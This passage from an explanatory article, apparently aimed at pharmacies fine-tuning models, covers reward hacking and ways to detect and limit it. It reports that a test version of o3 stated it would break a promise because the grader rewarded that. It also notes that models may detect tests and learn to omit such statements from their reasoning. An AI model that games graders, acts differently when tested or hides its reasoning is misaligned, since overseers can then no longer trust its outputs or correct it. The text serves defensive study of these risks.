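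The o3 results show that long training against graders can produce reward-seeking. They come from a single training run, and most of the tests were short coding tasks. The versions tested had no safety training, so the results don't show that the released o3 would behave this way, or that fine-tuning on 500 filtered answers would make a pharmacy's model a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues warn that further training may not remove the behaviour, because the model may learn only what the grader rewards in one more situation.

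### Reducing the risk

The most practical protection is a held-out checker, which the developer never uses to filter training data or supply rewards. In the example of the 10 remaining violations, a second checker that caught six of them would reveal the problem, and filtering with it would leave four. The reinforcement-learning version of Answer-Then-Check was trained on Llama Guard's verdicts, but the HarmBench classifier also rated 99.6 per cent of its responses safe, and a third classifier gave an average safety score of 0.98. These results suggest that the model learned more than how to satisfy Llama Guard, although automatic classifiers can miss the same violations.

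A checker stays held out only if its scores don't influence the model's training or selection. A developer who trains 20 versions and releases the one with the highest score from a held-out checker has done best-of-20 selection against that checker, so it is no longer held out. The pharmacy should use one checker to choose between versions and keep another for the final test. Pharmacists should also read a random sample of answers at the end.

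Keeping a checker out of training works less well against reward-seeking, because a model that detects a test may pass an unfamiliar checker as easily as a familiar one. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing saved versions of the model throughout training, when a growing grader gap could give early warning. Few pharmacies could do this themselves, but they could ask their model's supplier whether it does.

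The model's reasoning can also give warning of misbehavior. The late version of o3 often stated in its reasoning that it would break its promise because the grader would reward doing so. If training rewards the reasoning as well as the answer, a model might learn to leave such statements out. Answer-Then-Check rewards the safety of its summaries, and SAVeR² scores the reasoning too. Safe-completion training scores only the final response, so it puts less direct pressure on the reasoning.

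Sun and colleagues argue that a single safety score for a whole response encourages reward hacking, so they score four things separately: whether the reasoning assesses safety, whether anything in the response is harmful, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice. This makes it harder to earn a high total with a superficial refusal. But one model supplies all four scores, so an error in its knowledge of medicines could affect them all.

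Another approach is to accept that some reward hacking will occur and try to limit what the model learns from it. In inoculation prompting, the developer's instructions during training permit the behaviour that the flawed grader rewards, so the model doesn't learn to act against its instructions. Højmark and colleagues note that this helps only partly and can have unwanted effects elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes channelling such habits into a harmless form of reward-seeking. If pharmacists find that the reward model favours confident doses, they should fix it before the next round of training, because that is simpler than managing what the model learns from it.
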